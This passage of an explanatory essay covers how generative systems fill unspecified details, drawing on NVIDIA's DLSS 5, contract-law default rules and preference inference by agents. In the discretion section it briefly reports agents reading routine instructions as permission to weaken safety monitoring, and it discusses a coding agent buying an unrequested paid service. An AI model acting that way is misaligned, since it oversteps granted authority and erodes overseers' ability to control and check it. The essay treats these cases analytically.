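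The research paper *DLSS 5* describes the system as a diffusion model that finishes each frame in one step, where an ordinary image generator takes many. For every frame, the model receives the rendered picture, motion vectors (which record how each part of the picture is moving), information from earlier frames, and the settings the game's artists chose. During training, the researchers also used the renderer's information about the scene to keep the output faithful to it. The paper does not list that information among the inputs for a running game, so the model has to infer from the picture which pixels are skin, cloth or glass. TechSpot (2026) notes that the model can still get details wrong when one object partly hides another.

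A 4K game frame has 8.3 million pixels, so it contains far more information than the hospital layout and its caption, which hold about 320 bits. The frame fixes who is in the scene, where they stand and what they wear. But it leaves open how surfaces would look if the studio had been able to render them fully, and those details can carry meaning. In a game version of the hospital scene, the frame would already show a particular patient, but skin tone and the shadows around the eyes would still affect how ill the patient looks.

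Even a complete game frame is a coarse specification for DLSS 5. Earlier versions of DLSS aimed for the frame that the card would have computed with more time, but DLSS 5 has no such correct answer. According to Club386's *Nvidia unveils DLSS 5 game developer controls, stressing it respects artistic intent*, Edward Liu, who directs applied deep learning research at NVIDIA, said there is no reference picture to show how these scenes ought to look, so several results could make sense and the game's developers have to choose among them.

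NVIDIA stresses that DLSS 5 is deterministic, meaning identical input produces identical output. Games need this because a face that changed at random between frames would be useless. Determinism makes the details DLSS 5 adds repeatable, but it doesn't show that anybody wanted them. Rerunning the model also can't reveal which details the input left open, because DLSS 5 adds the same skin texture every time.

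### The backlash over faces

NVIDIA (2026) announced DLSS 5 on March 16, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it "the GPT moment for graphics". The company demonstrated it in *Resident Evil Requiem*, *Starfield*, *Hogwarts Legacy* and a football game, and named Bethesda, Capcom and Ubisoft among its partner studios.

Players objected at once, above all to the faces of two characters in *Resident Evil Requiem*, Grace Ashcroft and Leon Kennedy. A typical headline was PC Gamer's *DLSS 5 clearly overwrites game characters with AI beauty standards*. Engadget's *Gamers are right to be disgusted by NVIDIA's DLSS 5* reports that its writer searched social media that night and found nobody who was truly positive. One night of angry posts is a poor sample of players, but TechRadar's otherwise favourable *I played NBA 2K27 with Nvidia's DLSS 5 at Gamescom* reports that game developers objected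 too.

Critics could see what the model had added because NVIDIA showed the same scenes with DLSS 5 on and off. Many also knew from earlier games what Leon Kennedy should look like. A person who receives a single generated picture of a doctor has neither advantage.

Huang replied that the critics were "completely wrong" and that developers would keep full artistic control. NVIDIA also argues that its model leaves the shape of a face exactly as the artists designed it. This answers the charge that DLSS 5 swaps a studio's 3D characters for generated ones, a charge Mujtaba (2026) also rejects in *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Hands Over Full Control To Artists*. It doesn't fully answer the complaint about beauty standards, because players see the final image, and shading can change how a face looks without changing its shape, as make-up does.

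Given the audit by Alvero and colleagues, it would not be surprising if DLSS 5 had a bias toward conventional good looks. But they tested generators that work from text, so their results can't establish what DLSS 5 does to a particular character.

NVIDIA presented its controls in detail in July at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference. It had already promised settings for intensity, colour grading and masking in its March announcement, before the backlash, though the backlash probably affected how much attention NVIDIA gave the controls. By release, NVIDIA had also refined the model and reduced the hardware it needed from two top graphics cards to one.

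DLSS 5 came out on September 3 in the basketball game *NBA 2K27*. TweakTown (2026) judged from NVIDIA's comparison pictures that the technology had improved a lot since March. The choice of game helped, because *NBA 2K27* imitates a television broadcast and shows real athletes whose faces the studio, Visual Concepts, has scanned. Anyone can compare the result with the player. Leon Kennedy has no such original, so "more realistic" could mean many different faces for him. TechRadar's writer thought the basketball game was arguably the most suitable game for DLSS 5, but worried about how other studios would use it.

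The dispute continued after the release. On September 12, *Why is the internet so upset about NVIDIA's DLSS 5?* (James, 2026) still summed up the critics' view as "AI slop filter". NVIDIA's *DLSS 5 Comes To Hogwarts Legacy & RTX Spark* (2026) announced a second game in October and a faster model that would replace the original in *NBA 2K27*. Such an update could change how a game looks even if its artists have changed nothing, much as a new version of a language model can break a requirement that a prompt never stated.

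### What the controls reach

Studios that adopt DLSS 5 get several controls, while their players can only switch it on or off.

| Control | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Choice of model | Which of several separately trained models finishes the picture. A studio can use one throughout or switch between scenes |
| Structure Intensity | The strength of fine effects, such as reflections, small shadows and light passing through skin |
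| Tone Intensity | The strength of changes to broad lighting and colour. At zero, the game's own colours remain |
| Automatic mask | Where the effect applies, using the system's own recognition of objects such as characters |
| Engine mask | The settings for particular objects that the artists select in the game engine |
| Per-pixel mask | How strongly the effect applies at each point, for example across a face |

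At SIGGRAPH, NVIDIA showed three models, labelled A, B and C, that produce different pictures from the same frame. By comparing the pictures, a studio can see some of the details the frame didn't settle, which a deterministic system would hide. Three models are a small sample, though, and they may tend to fill in some details the same way.

The two intensity settings, Structure and Tone, divide the model's changes by scale. A studio that likes the finer shadows but wants to keep its own colours can turn Structure up and set Tone to zero. A studio that likes the new reflections but not the new skin has to use a mask to give skin and other surfaces different settings, because Structure controls both.

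The automatic mask is quick to use and lets a studio enhance a background while changing the characters less. It depends on the system recognising the characters correctly. With an engine mask, artists select the objects themselves. NVIDIA demonstrated separate Structure and Tone settings for bottles, grapes and a pitcher in one still life.

Visual Concepts went further with faces. Its senior producer, Peter Kavic, says on NVIDIA's site that the team sets the overall style to match its existing art direction, then uses a per-pixel mask to adjust detail on the characters to respect the athletes' likenesses. Killian (2026), in *NVIDIA Details How DLSS 5 Developer Controls Tame AI Over-Rendering*, singles out this mask as the one interesting new detail in a later NVIDIA post for developers. Visual Concepts wanted to limit the model pixel by pixel even though it had scanned faces and a close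 partnership with NVIDIA.

These controls only let an artist choose a model, the strength of its effect and where it applies. The artist can't specify the result directly, for instance by painting the freckles a character should have. To get a particular look, the artist has to change the game's own textures or lighting and see how the model's output changes. The film crew had more options, since it could paint a correction, retrain the model on new pictures or regenerate one region.

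### Whether DLSS 5 is generative

Critics used "generative AI" as an accusation, and some defenders denied that the term applied. TweakTown's *DLSS 5 was trained to 'preserve artistic intent'* states that DLSS 5 "isn't a generative AI model" because NVIDIA built it only to add realistic lighting. But NVIDIA has described DLSS 5 as generative. Huang spoke in March of combining hand-crafted rendering with generative AI, and the research paper is subtitled "Generative Neural Rendering".

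The research paper distinguishes between reconstructing a picture that a slower renderer could have produced and generating the final appearance, and it describes DLSS 5 as the first DLSS technology to generate the final appearance. A model can be generative even if its purpose is narrow, though TweakTown is right that DLSS 5 has a limited scope. It doesn't invent characters or rooms from a text prompt, and the frame limits what it can do.

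This difference matters more than the label because it determines what counts as an error. If an upscaler draws a fence post in the wrong place, an engineer can render the scene slowly and show that the post is wrong. That check doesn't work for the depth of a shadow under Leon Kennedy's cheekbone. The slower renderer would produce a shadow too, but NVIDIA's case for DLSS 5 is that conventional rendering doesn't look realistic enough. Since that shadow can't be the standard, the only test left is whether the people responsible for the character accept the result.

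In its launch article, NVIDIA tends to assume that developers want the detail DLSS 5 adds. It describes this detail as something limited computing power had forced them to leave out, and says DLSS 5 lets them realise their "original artistic vision". That is plausible for a basketball game made to resemble television, but much less so for a game whose artists simplified faces because they liked them that way.

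### Games whose makers had not adopted it

Modders, players who alter games without working for the studio, soon tested DLSS 5 on such games. In late August, before the official release, an unfinished copy of the model appeared in the installation files of *NBA 2K27*. TechSpot's *Nvidia DLSS 5 is getting modded into just about every game* (2026) reports that modders added it first to *Control* and then to dozens of other games. Their tool, RenoDX, could apply it to any game that supported high-quality upscaling. By September 3, according to TweakTown's *New DLSS 5 Swapper tool can mod DLSS 5 into games* (2026), another tool had automated the process and extended it to games without DLSS support.

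The results varied widely. In most games the model added shadows and deepened existing ones. In stylised games such as *Final Fantasy VII Rebirth*, the realistic skin could clash with the original design. These examples are weak evidence of how a studio would use DLSS 5. The modders had an unfinished copy, apparently with only one of the three planned models, and the games' artists had set no masks. TechSpot notes that some modders also pushed the effect to extremes, while others applied it more lightly.

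The game frames are better evidence about defaults. Without direction from a game's makers, the model still produces a polished picture, which leans toward photorealism whatever style the artists intended. Veo's first version of the howling dog also leaned toward photorealism, but He's team treated this as a fault and trained it out. For NVIDIA, photorealism is the purpose of the product.

The mods also changed who controlled the effect. NVIDIA's design lets the studio choose the settings and gives the player a single switch. RenoDX gave its users sliders for the effect's strength, so a modder could have more say over the look of *Control* than someone who bought *NBA 2K27* and played it unmodded. The studio that made *Control* had no say in the modded versions.

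Meikleham (2026), in *NVIDIA's controversial DLSS 5 is coming to RTX Remix*, reports that NVIDIA has since made a similar arrangement official and is adding DLSS 5 to its own platform for remastering classic games. NVIDIA wrote at DLSS 5's launch that "the artist directs what may change". On a modding platform, that artist may not have worked on the original game.

### Coarser frames and missing parts of the picture

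Some research systems leave much more of a game's appearance to the model. In *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026), the game engine renders only a low-poly proxy, a rough version of the scene built from simple shapes, and a video model turns it into the picture the player sees. The researchers trained that model on matching pairs of videos from Unreal Engine 5. The proxy can fix where a wall stands and how the camera moves past it, but a studio would have to specify the wall's material some other way or accept whatever the model had learned from its training pairs.

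*Matrix-Game 4.0* also describes related systems, including SolarRenderer, which can start from skeletons, sketches or point clouds. Another, AlayaRenderer-Flash, works from G-buffers, in which a game's renderer records properties of the visible surfaces. It runs at 31.5 frames a second on a data-centre chip, but each frame has about one twenty-second as many pixels as a 4K frame. Commercial products such as DLSS 5 start from a nearly finished frame, partly for speed and partly because studios can more easily accept a model that adjusts their work than one that replaces most of it.

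A model can also supply things that the input doesn't contain. Ada's extra tuft of hair is a small example, and it was well controlled because Lu chose the place and the team could compare the result with drawings of the character. Extending an old film is harder. Meera Hahn, a DeepMind researcher on Ada's film, had earlier worked on "The Wizard of Oz" at Sphere (SIGGRAPH, 2026). That show adapts the 1939 film to a huge screen in Las Vegas that curves around the audience, and a picture composed for an ordinary cinema has no content for most of that screen.

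Anything added beside the original picture has to match its lines, colours and movement where the two meet. Further from that edge, the original footage determines less of what the added picture should show. Other shots of the same set may show what stood to the left of the camera, but if they don't, someone has to choose. The choice can also affect the original part of the scene. If an actor walks out of a shot in the 1939 film, the wider picture has to show where the actor goes or explain the disappearance in some other way.

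### What professionals kept and what it cost

The productions differ in how much they gave the model and in who could correct it.

| | "Dear Upstairs Neighbors" | *NBA 2K27* | Games changed by modders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fixed | Story, designs, motion, timing and framing | Scanned faces, textures, animation and lights | The same kinds of detail, often for a different style |
| The model supplied | Paint texture, finished surfaces, small missing parts | Fine shadows, skin, hair and some colour | The same, without the studio's direction |
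| Who judged the result | The director and crew, in regular reviews | The studio, then the public | Modders and people who saw their pictures |
| Means of correction | Repainting, retraining, regenerating a region | Choice of model, strength and masks | Mainly strength |

The film crew and Visual Concepts kept the details that let an audience recognise a character and follow a performance. They left to AI the surfaces that would have taken too long to paint or render. Some of these surfaces were still important. The changing paint in "Dear Upstairs Neighbors" expresses Ada's state of mind, as He wanted. The crew could leave the individual brushstrokes to a model because they had first taught it the style, and because the director could reject any shot where the paint was wrong.

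That arrangement took a lot of skilled work. Google names the makers of four animated shots, and each shot had at least one animator preparing the motion and at least one researcher working on the final look. SIGGRAPH's podcast about the film featured one animator and four research scientists or engineers, though a graphics conference would be expected to invite more researchers. Few studios can assign a research team to build tools for a short film. He told No Film School that saving time was never the goal, and that the crew wanted a painted look that would have been difficult to achieve before. Neither He nor Google gives hours or a budget, so it is unclear whether this way of working is cheaper than painting by hand.

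DLSS 5 requires less work from a studio. NVIDIA built it into the same software framework as its earlier DLSS features and calls the integration straightforward. The remaining work is choosing models, setting strengths and drawing masks, and it grows with the number of scenes and objects the studio wants to treat separately. A studio can skip this work and still ship the feature, but the model's defaults will then determine how its characters' skin looks.

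DLSS 5 slows games down, and the leaked version could halve a game's frame rate. NVIDIA advertises up to 370 frames a second for *NBA 2K27* with DLSS 5, but that figure includes other features that raise the frame rate. Jon Peddie Research, a graphics market analyst, noted at launch that NVIDIA had published no comparison isolating the effect of DLSS 5 on frame rate. Killian (2026), in *How To Mod NVIDIA DLSS 5 Neural Rendering Into Unsupported Games*, found the October version considerably faster, but still a heavy load on the graphics card.

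The two official productions also differ in how much of the result anyone can check. A short film has a fixed number of shots, and He's crew could look at each one until it was satisfied. A game produces new frames in response to the player's actions. Visual Concepts can examine an athlete's face under the arena lights from many angles and adjust the mask, but players will mostly see frames that nobody at the studio has looked at.

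## Intent as the standard for filling gaps

Most people who type a caption or a one-line brief never check the result as closely as a film crew does, so it matters a lot what the system aims for when it fills in the open details. A common view is that it should choose what the requester would have wanted. That phrase can mean three things, and the standard works better for some than for others.

### Three senses of intent

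A held wish is one the requester has but hasn't stated. Suppose a hospital's communications officer sends the layout with the doctor, patient and window, and assumes the result will be a photograph. If asked beforehand, the officer would say so at once, and would regard a cartoon as a mistake.

A recognised preference is one the requester would discover by looking at options. The officer may never have thought about whether the doctor looks at the patient or at the test result. When shown both pictures, the officer picks the one where the doctor looks at the patient, and would pick it whichever picture came first. Most of the latent preferences in Wagner and colleagues' scheme are of this kind.

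A formed preference exists only because of the result. The officer may like the snow that the generator happens to put outside the window and decide on a winter brochure, but would have wanted summer if the first picture had shown a summer garden. Anchoring, the pull of a first finished result, can create such preferences.

The same open detail can involve any of the three senses of intent. The doctor's gender is a held wish if the brochure advertises a particular surgeon. It is a recognised preference if the officer realises only when comparing pictures that a woman would suit the clinic better, and a formed one if the officer gets used to the first doctor the generator drew. The officer probably has no intent in any sense about the folds of the curtain.

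A system can get a preference wrong if the requester already had it, even if they recognised it only on seeing the picture, because that preference doesn't depend on what the system produces. But the system can't use a preference that forms in response to the picture to decide what to draw. The officer would have been satisfied with either snow or summer, whichever the picture showed. A requester's happiness with the finished picture is therefore only weak evidence that the system matched an intention.

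### The argument for following intent

The case for filling gaps as the requester would have wanted needs four premises:

1. Authority: the requester has the right to decide what the result is like.
2. Fact: there is something the requester would want for the open detail.
3. Estimate: the system can work out roughly what that is.
4. Priority: nobody else has a claim on the detail that outweighs the requester's.

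Lawyers have argued about similar premises for decades, because courts often have to supply a term that a contract lacks.

A person's authority over what they wrote doesn't obviously extend to what they left out. Stone (2026), in *Democratic Defaults*, cites the legal scholar Richard Craswell's argument that theories that justify contract law by the morality of promising give courts no way to decide how to fill gaps. A promise binds people because they made it, and nobody promised anything about the missing term. Similarly, the officer who drew three boxes chose a composition but made no decision about the light.

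One reply is that the officer's authority comes from responsibility for the brochure rather than from the caption. The officer will publish the brochure and answer for it, and can send the picture back. The officer therefore has a right to overrule any detail the system fills in, which is a good reason for the system to aim for details the officer would accept. A weaker reply is that silence can be a kind of consent. The legal scholar Randy Barnett argued this for people who stay silent when they know which rule will apply, but few people who type a caption know what the generator usually draws.

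Economists assign authority differently. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* describes a standard result that when a contract can't cover everything, joint profit is highest if the right to decide the rest goes to the party whose unwritten decisions affect that profit most. For the brief "add sign-in to my app", that party could well be the coding agent. But the result relies on the deciding party also keeping the profit, as an owner does, and a coding agent loses nothing if a thief steals the app's passwords.

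Intent can't fill a gap when there is no wish to find. In *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, Ben-Shahar (2009) points out that some common gaps, such as a missing price, concern only how two parties divide the gains. No single price is best for both, so Ben-Shahar explores filling the gap in favour of the party with more bargaining power. A lone requester doesn't bargain with anyone, but many requests come from groups. For example, a hospital's doctors may want the patient in a picture to look well, while its fundraisers want the patient to look ill. If they agree on a caption that doesn't mention how the patient looks, they have no shared wish about the patient's face.

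In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) accept that nothing can be recovered when parties knowingly left a disagreement open, which they call a "true gap", but they argue that such gaps are rarer than legal scholars suppose. Often the parties shared an understanding that wasn't worth writing down, or never thought about the problem. In both cases, the rest of the contract is evidence of what they would have written.

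### How well readers can recover a missing term

Arbel and Hoffman tested how strong that evidence is. They took three real contracts, hid one clause in each, and described a dispute that the clause would have settled. In one dispute, a musician cancelled a concert after an injury, and the hidden clause determined whether the booking agency still earned its commission. Readers chose among four answers.

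| Reader and material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 465 members of the public | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Six language models | 88% |
| The models, with only the contract's title and the dispute | 68% |
| The models, with the contract rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |

The models did far better than the people, but most of their success didn't depend on the particular contract. They scored 63 points above guessing with the full text and 43 points above guessing with only the title and the dispute. This matches Arbel and Hoffman's estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals. The drop after the rewriting suggests that the text also mattered.

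A second test used 119 recent commercial contracts, and the models again found the right answer 87 percent of the time. They scored 94 percent when the hidden clause followed the usual commercial or legal rule and 60 percent when it departed from it. A language model classified the clauses as usual or unusual, so the exact split is uncertain. All six models failed on the same five contracts, each of which reversed a convention. One let a licensee pass its rights on to anyone without asking the licensor. Arbel and Hoffman say the models beat every human group even on unusual deals, but the people had judged only the three original disputes, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

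Models can also infer what people want in general but get the details wrong. In another of the original disputes, a manufacturer had made extra bottles because a drinks company forecast that it would need them. In 84 runs, the models correctly answered that the company had to pay, but all 84 answers to a follow-up question about how much were wrong. In 81 of them, the model chose the price listed at the start of the contract, while the hidden clause allowed either the current price or the cost of materials and storage.

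These results support the estimate premise for ordinary requests and weaken it for unusual ones. They can't test the fact premise, because a right answer always existed: the researchers hid clauses that the parties had written. A negotiated contract also contains much more evidence than a 20-word caption. For the hospital picture, a system that estimates the officer's wishes from the caption alone will mostly estimate what people who write such captions usually want.

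### Norms that fill the gaps in contracts

The priority premise is weakest when a choice affects other people, as password storage affects an app's users. Most owners would want safe storage after thinking about it, but relying on this makes the users' safety depend on the owner's character. Under the premise, an owner who understood the risk and accepted it to save money would be entitled to unsafe storage.

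A stronger reply limits intent to the choices that outside norms permit. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, give such norms a central role in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They start by observing that nobody can write a complete contract. People can't foresee every situation, and describing those they do foresee may cost more than it is worth. Some terms are useless because no court could check whether they were met. People may also leave a term out on purpose, expecting to settle it when they know more. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

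All of these reasons apply to the sign-in brief. The owner may not have thought about users who lose their phones, and may not think it worth describing every error message. The instruction "Make it feel trustworthy" is hard to test. The owner may prefer to wait for the first customers before deciding whether companies need shared accounts.

Contracts work despite their gaps because people read them in context. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. A vase then appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't cover vases. A human mover whose contract also omits vases walks around it. The mover knows that a court might award damages, the employer might fire them, other people would think badly of them, and they would feel ashamed. Laws and customs therefore add an implied term about vases to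 the human's contract.

Programming every such norm into a machine would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because norms depend on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment for treating badly injured patients, the mover should probably ignore the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would condemn. They regard this as a separate research problem from learning individual preferences, because a norm emerges from how a group behaves and can't be reduced to what each member wants.

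Norms explain password storage better than the owner's wishes do. A hired programmer would protect the passwords even if the owner were indifferent, because customers, other programmers and perhaps a court would blame them if they didn't. Norms also settle some details of the hospital picture. An illustrator would keep the patient decently covered without being told. Norms settle much less about the doctor's gender, because people disagree about what such pictures should show, and somebody has to choose whose norms the system follows. Developers' written rules for their models are one way of making that choice.

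A system needs a reason to follow a norm as well as the ability to predict it. Human workers expect penalties for breaking norms, and they also feel guilt. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that external penalties would be difficult to transfer to machines, and suggested building systems that count a community's likely disapproval against an action. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) provides a little evidence for that doubt. In one study of its simulated society of AI agents, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, so its behaviour reveals little about agents with ordinary instructions, but it suggests that punishment has little effect on a system whose instructions encourage the punished behaviour.

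### Majoritarian and penalty default rules

When a contract leaves something out, a court often applies a default rule, a term that holds unless the parties agree otherwise. Lawmakers or judges choose a default rule for a reason, whereas a model may have a default that nobody chose. In a 1989 article, *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner compared two ways of choosing default rules.

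A majoritarian default is the term most parties would have chosen. It saves them from having to write it, and the minority can write their own. A penalty default is a term that at least one party dislikes, which gives that party a reason to contract around it. Lawmakers set it against the better-informed party, because that party can reveal useful information by stating a different term. American sales law has an example of each. If a contract for goods omits the price, courts supply a reasonable one, but if it omits the quantity, they generally won't enforce it, which amounts to a default quantity of zero. Neither party wants that default, and both know the quantity they want far better than a judge does, so the rule pushes them to write it down.

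Applying a penalty default to AI systems requires knowing who is better informed. *Contract Law* (Craswell, 1998) distinguishes rules that force disclosure of the legal rule itself from rules that force disclosure of information about the other party. The app's owner knows who should be able to use the app, but the coding agent or its supplier is more likely to know what a sign-in service costs. The two kinds of rule therefore give different results for the running examples.

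| Open detail | Majoritarian default | Penalty default | Who has to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the doctor looks like | The age and gender most requesters would choose | A plain grey figure until someone describes the doctor | Requester |
| Who may create an account | Anyone with an email address | Nobody except the owner | Requester |
| An outside sign-in service | The one most owners would choose | No paid service until the owner has seen the price | The agent's side |

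Which rule is better depends on the costs. Let q be the share of requesters who want the popular option, L the cost to each of the others of getting it by mistake, and k the cost of stating a wish. If nobody speaks up under the majoritarian rule and everybody does under the penalty rule, the penalty rule is cheaper when

k < (1 − q) · L

Suppose 95 percent of owners want open registration, and each of the rest loses 1,000 minutes of work when strangers get into a private app. Under the majoritarian rule, owners then lose an average of 50 minutes each, while typing "staff only" or "anyone" takes one minute. For the light in the hospital picture, the majoritarian rule might take less time than specifying. If 60 percent of requesters want warm light and a new picture takes a minute, requesters lose an average of 0.4 minutes each under the rule, less than the half-minute it would take to describe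 the light.

The formula leaves out effects on anyone but the requester, which is a serious omission when the unspecified detail is the doctor's gender. If 60 percent of requesters would choose a man, a strict majoritarian default produces a man every time, so the people who see these pictures see only male doctors.

A majoritarian default must also suit people in very different situations. Schwartz and Scott observe in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project* that the few default rules commercial parties widely accept work in nearly any context. For example, a court can apply one common damages rule knowing only the contract price and the market price. Few details of a picture or an app can be settled with so little context. Open registration suits a public forum but could be disastrous for a hospital's patient records.

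What models produce most often isn't necessarily what most requesters would choose either. The coding agents that Ong and Vikati tested never limited failed sign-ins, but most owners would surely want a limit if they knew about the risk, so a majoritarian default would include one.

A penalty default works only if the person it is meant to prompt notices it. A grey figure in place of a doctor is obvious. The owner of an app that signs users out every five minutes would soon choose another limit, but might not notice a missing backup for years. Legal scholars disagree about whether courts use such rules. The *Florida State University Law Review* published both Eric Posner's *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* and Ayres's reply, *Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults*, in volume 33, issue 3 (2006).

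### Inferring wishes from how things were left

Default rules treat requesters alike, but a system can sometimes find evidence about a particular requester without asking. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If someone has been walking through a room for some time and the fragile vase in the middle is still intact, they have probably been avoiding it. A robot they send to the far door can infer that it should avoid the vase too.

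Their method considers possible sets of values θ that Alice might have and asks how likely each would have made the present state s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(path | θ)

The sum covers every sequence of actions that could have ended in s₀. The method assumes that Alice usually but not always picks actions that serve her values. It selects the θ that best explains the state and adds the resulting reward to the one she specified.

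The same reasoning can be applied to the sign-in brief. Suppose every picture in the existing app has a written description for blind users. An owner who cares about blind users leaves an app in that state with probability 0.9, and an indifferent owner with probability 0.05. If both kinds of owner were equally common beforehand, the probability that this one cares is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05) ≈ 95%

An agent should then make the new login page work for blind users too. But if the app's framework writes the descriptions automatically, an indifferent owner's app would have a 90 percent chance of looking the same, and the estimate falls back to 50 percent. The agent has to know what would have happened without the owner's effort. Shah and colleagues gave their robot this knowledge and a hand-written list of the features that might matter, and they call both assumptions unrealistic.

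In small simulated worlds, they compared the method with two simpler ones that penalise changes to the room. One world had a basket with two apples in it, and the robot inferred that Alice wanted more apples picked, although its stated reward was zero. In another, a toy train was still running and one battery was missing. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, and delivered a fresh battery. Robots that only avoided changes did nothing about the apples, and failed to deliver the battery when the stated goal didn't include the train.

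The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot broke it. The simpler methods avoided the vase because they penalise change regardless of what the person wants. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered more routes, including some past the vase, so it avoided the vase again.

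Password storage in an app that has never had accounts is like the distant vase. The owner has had no passwords to protect, so the existing code contains no direct evidence of how much they care about protecting them. The hospital layout provides even less evidence because it starts from a blank page, although the hospital's earlier brochures might help.

The method also depends on how long the robot assumes Alice has been at work. If she has gathered only two apples and the robot assumes she had 100 steps, it concludes she hardly wants apples. The inferred values usually favour keeping things as they are, which conflicts with a request for change. An owner who asks for sign-in wants the app to stop being open to everyone, even though its present state suggests that openness is fine. Shah and colleagues settled such conflicts by adding the inferred reward to the specified one with an adjustable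 weight, and suggested that a robot might instead tell Alice about the conflict.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later extended the idea to simulated bodies, where a program can't list every possible past. The system learned to work backwards from a state to the actions that probably led to it, and reproduced a particular skill from a single state. A coding agent has richer evidence because it can read a whole program and its history, but it can overlook that evidence, as happened in Alves and colleagues' migration test.

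### Personal histories and old choices

Recent systems use records of a person's past actions. *PersonalAlign* (2026) sorts requests by how often similar ones appear in a user's history. A rare request needs a full description, a familiar one needs only a few words, and for a routine the agent can act on the time and situation without any instruction. *ColorAgent* (2025) uses past records to rewrite a request into a personalised one. This resembles prompt rewriting for images, except that the added details come from the user's habits. Records can also help explain why a user did something. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IntPro*, note that one action may fit several purposes, and their system chooses between them by searching the user's history for similar situations.

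*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well phone agents make such inferences, using a fictional user with 3,051 recorded activities and 130 incomplete requests, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The history shows which restaurant the user means, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests. The best of seven agents, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6 percent of the required actions but got everything right in only 47.7 percent of the tasks. It scored 76.3 percent on choices that could be inferred from the history and 51.3 percent on those that only the user could settle.

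On the choices that past behaviour could settle, the smaller model Qwen3.8-27B scored 35 percent with no history and 63 percent with just the 50 most relevant events. Adding the remaining events didn't improve the score. As the history grew, the model also asked about fewer of the details it couldn't know, 21.2 percent of them instead of 33.6, so a long record seems to have made it less likely to find out what was different this time.

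Agents also made worse personal choices when the user's wishes differed from their habits. In some tasks, the user normally took cheap rides but asked for a premium one. In others, the user had recently switched to aisle seats after years of choosing windows. Average scores on personal choices fell in both kinds of task, though the agents carried out the required actions about as well as before. There were only 21 such tasks, all with the same fictional user, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

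These results give some support to the worry that personalisation entrenches old choices. The risk is greater if the history includes choices the system made. Suppose a coding agent picks a sign-in library for an owner's first app, the owner accepts it without comment, and the agent treats this as a preference and uses the same library in the next nine apps. The history then contains ten choices of that library, though the owner never chose it. Ning and colleagues used a fixed history, so their test couldn't detect this loop.

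*APeB* (2026) tests whether agents can infer a shopper's hidden preferences from a vague search and past behaviour, and checks their answers against what the shopper finally bought. But the shopper bought it after looking closely at several competing products, so the purchase may reflect a preference formed while browsing, which an agent couldn't have discovered at the start.

One response is to infer why people made their earlier choices. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) looks for a user's motivations in records of what they do on a computer, and reports that an agent using them proposed actions that better addressed people's underlying needs. For example, an owner may have used passwords in three earlier apps only because they were quick to set up. An agent that understood this could suggest a newer method that is even quicker. But a guess about motives is harder to check than a count of past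 choices, and a wrong guess could affect many decisions at once. A simpler safeguard would be to record which choices the person made and which the system filled in, and count only the person's as evidence of what they want.

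## Discretion: when to decide, state an assumption or ask

After a system guesses what a requester wants, it still has to decide whether to act on the guess. Discretion is room to choose among permitted options without further instruction. A coding agent told to "add sign-in to my app" has discretion over variable names and probably over the user table's layout. It's much less clear that the agent may sign the owner up for a paid service.

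### Choosing a means and widening a permission

Picking a table layout and buying a subscription both fill gaps in the brief. The agent needs to store accounts somewhere, so the brief implies permission to create a table and choose its layout. Nothing in the brief implies permission to spend the owner's money, and an agent that buys the subscription because it helps with sign-in is wrongly treating the goal as that permission.

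One way to tell these apart is to imagine the owner's complaint. An owner who dislikes the table layout will object to the layout itself, so a better one would resolve the complaint. But an owner who finds an unexpected charge will object that the agent didn't ask, even if the service is excellent.

Some errors involve no discretion because the user has already specified the detail. In an example from She and colleagues, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent proposes to send him $30 instead.

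An agent that reads a permission more broadly than intended is harder to spot when each step looks like ordinary work. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Weak and strong discretion

In the 1967 essay *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the ring around it. Dworkin distinguished three senses of the word. A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced soldiers on patrol has discretion in a weak sense, because applying the order's standard takes judgement. An official whose decision nobody can overturn has discretion in another weak sense. A sergeant who may take any five soldiers has strong discretion, because the order sets no standard for choosing, though others can still criticise the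 sergeant for choosing stupidly or maliciously.

A coding agent has weak discretion when told to "use a suitable database" and strong discretion when told to "make the button any colour you like". Silence is harder to classify. If a brief doesn't mention password storage, the agent's discretion is still weak because professional standards apply, though the omission may look like a grant of strong discretion. An agent that treats every silence as strong discretion can leave out a limit on failed sign-ins without disobeying any instruction.

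Discretion in the sense of making final decisions also applies to agents. An owner can in principle reverse almost anything a coding agent does, but a choice that nobody looks at is final in practice, even though nobody gave the agent final authority.

Discretion also enters earlier, when developers train a model on human comparisons. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use the term "alignment discretion" for the latitude annotators have in judging which of two answers is better. To measure it, they check which answer each of a set of principles favours, with three possible results:

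- If at least one principle favours an answer and none opposes it, the principles agree and leave nothing to decide.
- If they favour different answers, the annotator has to weigh them, which resembles weak discretion.
- If no principle favours either answer, the annotator can choose freely, which is close to strong discretion.

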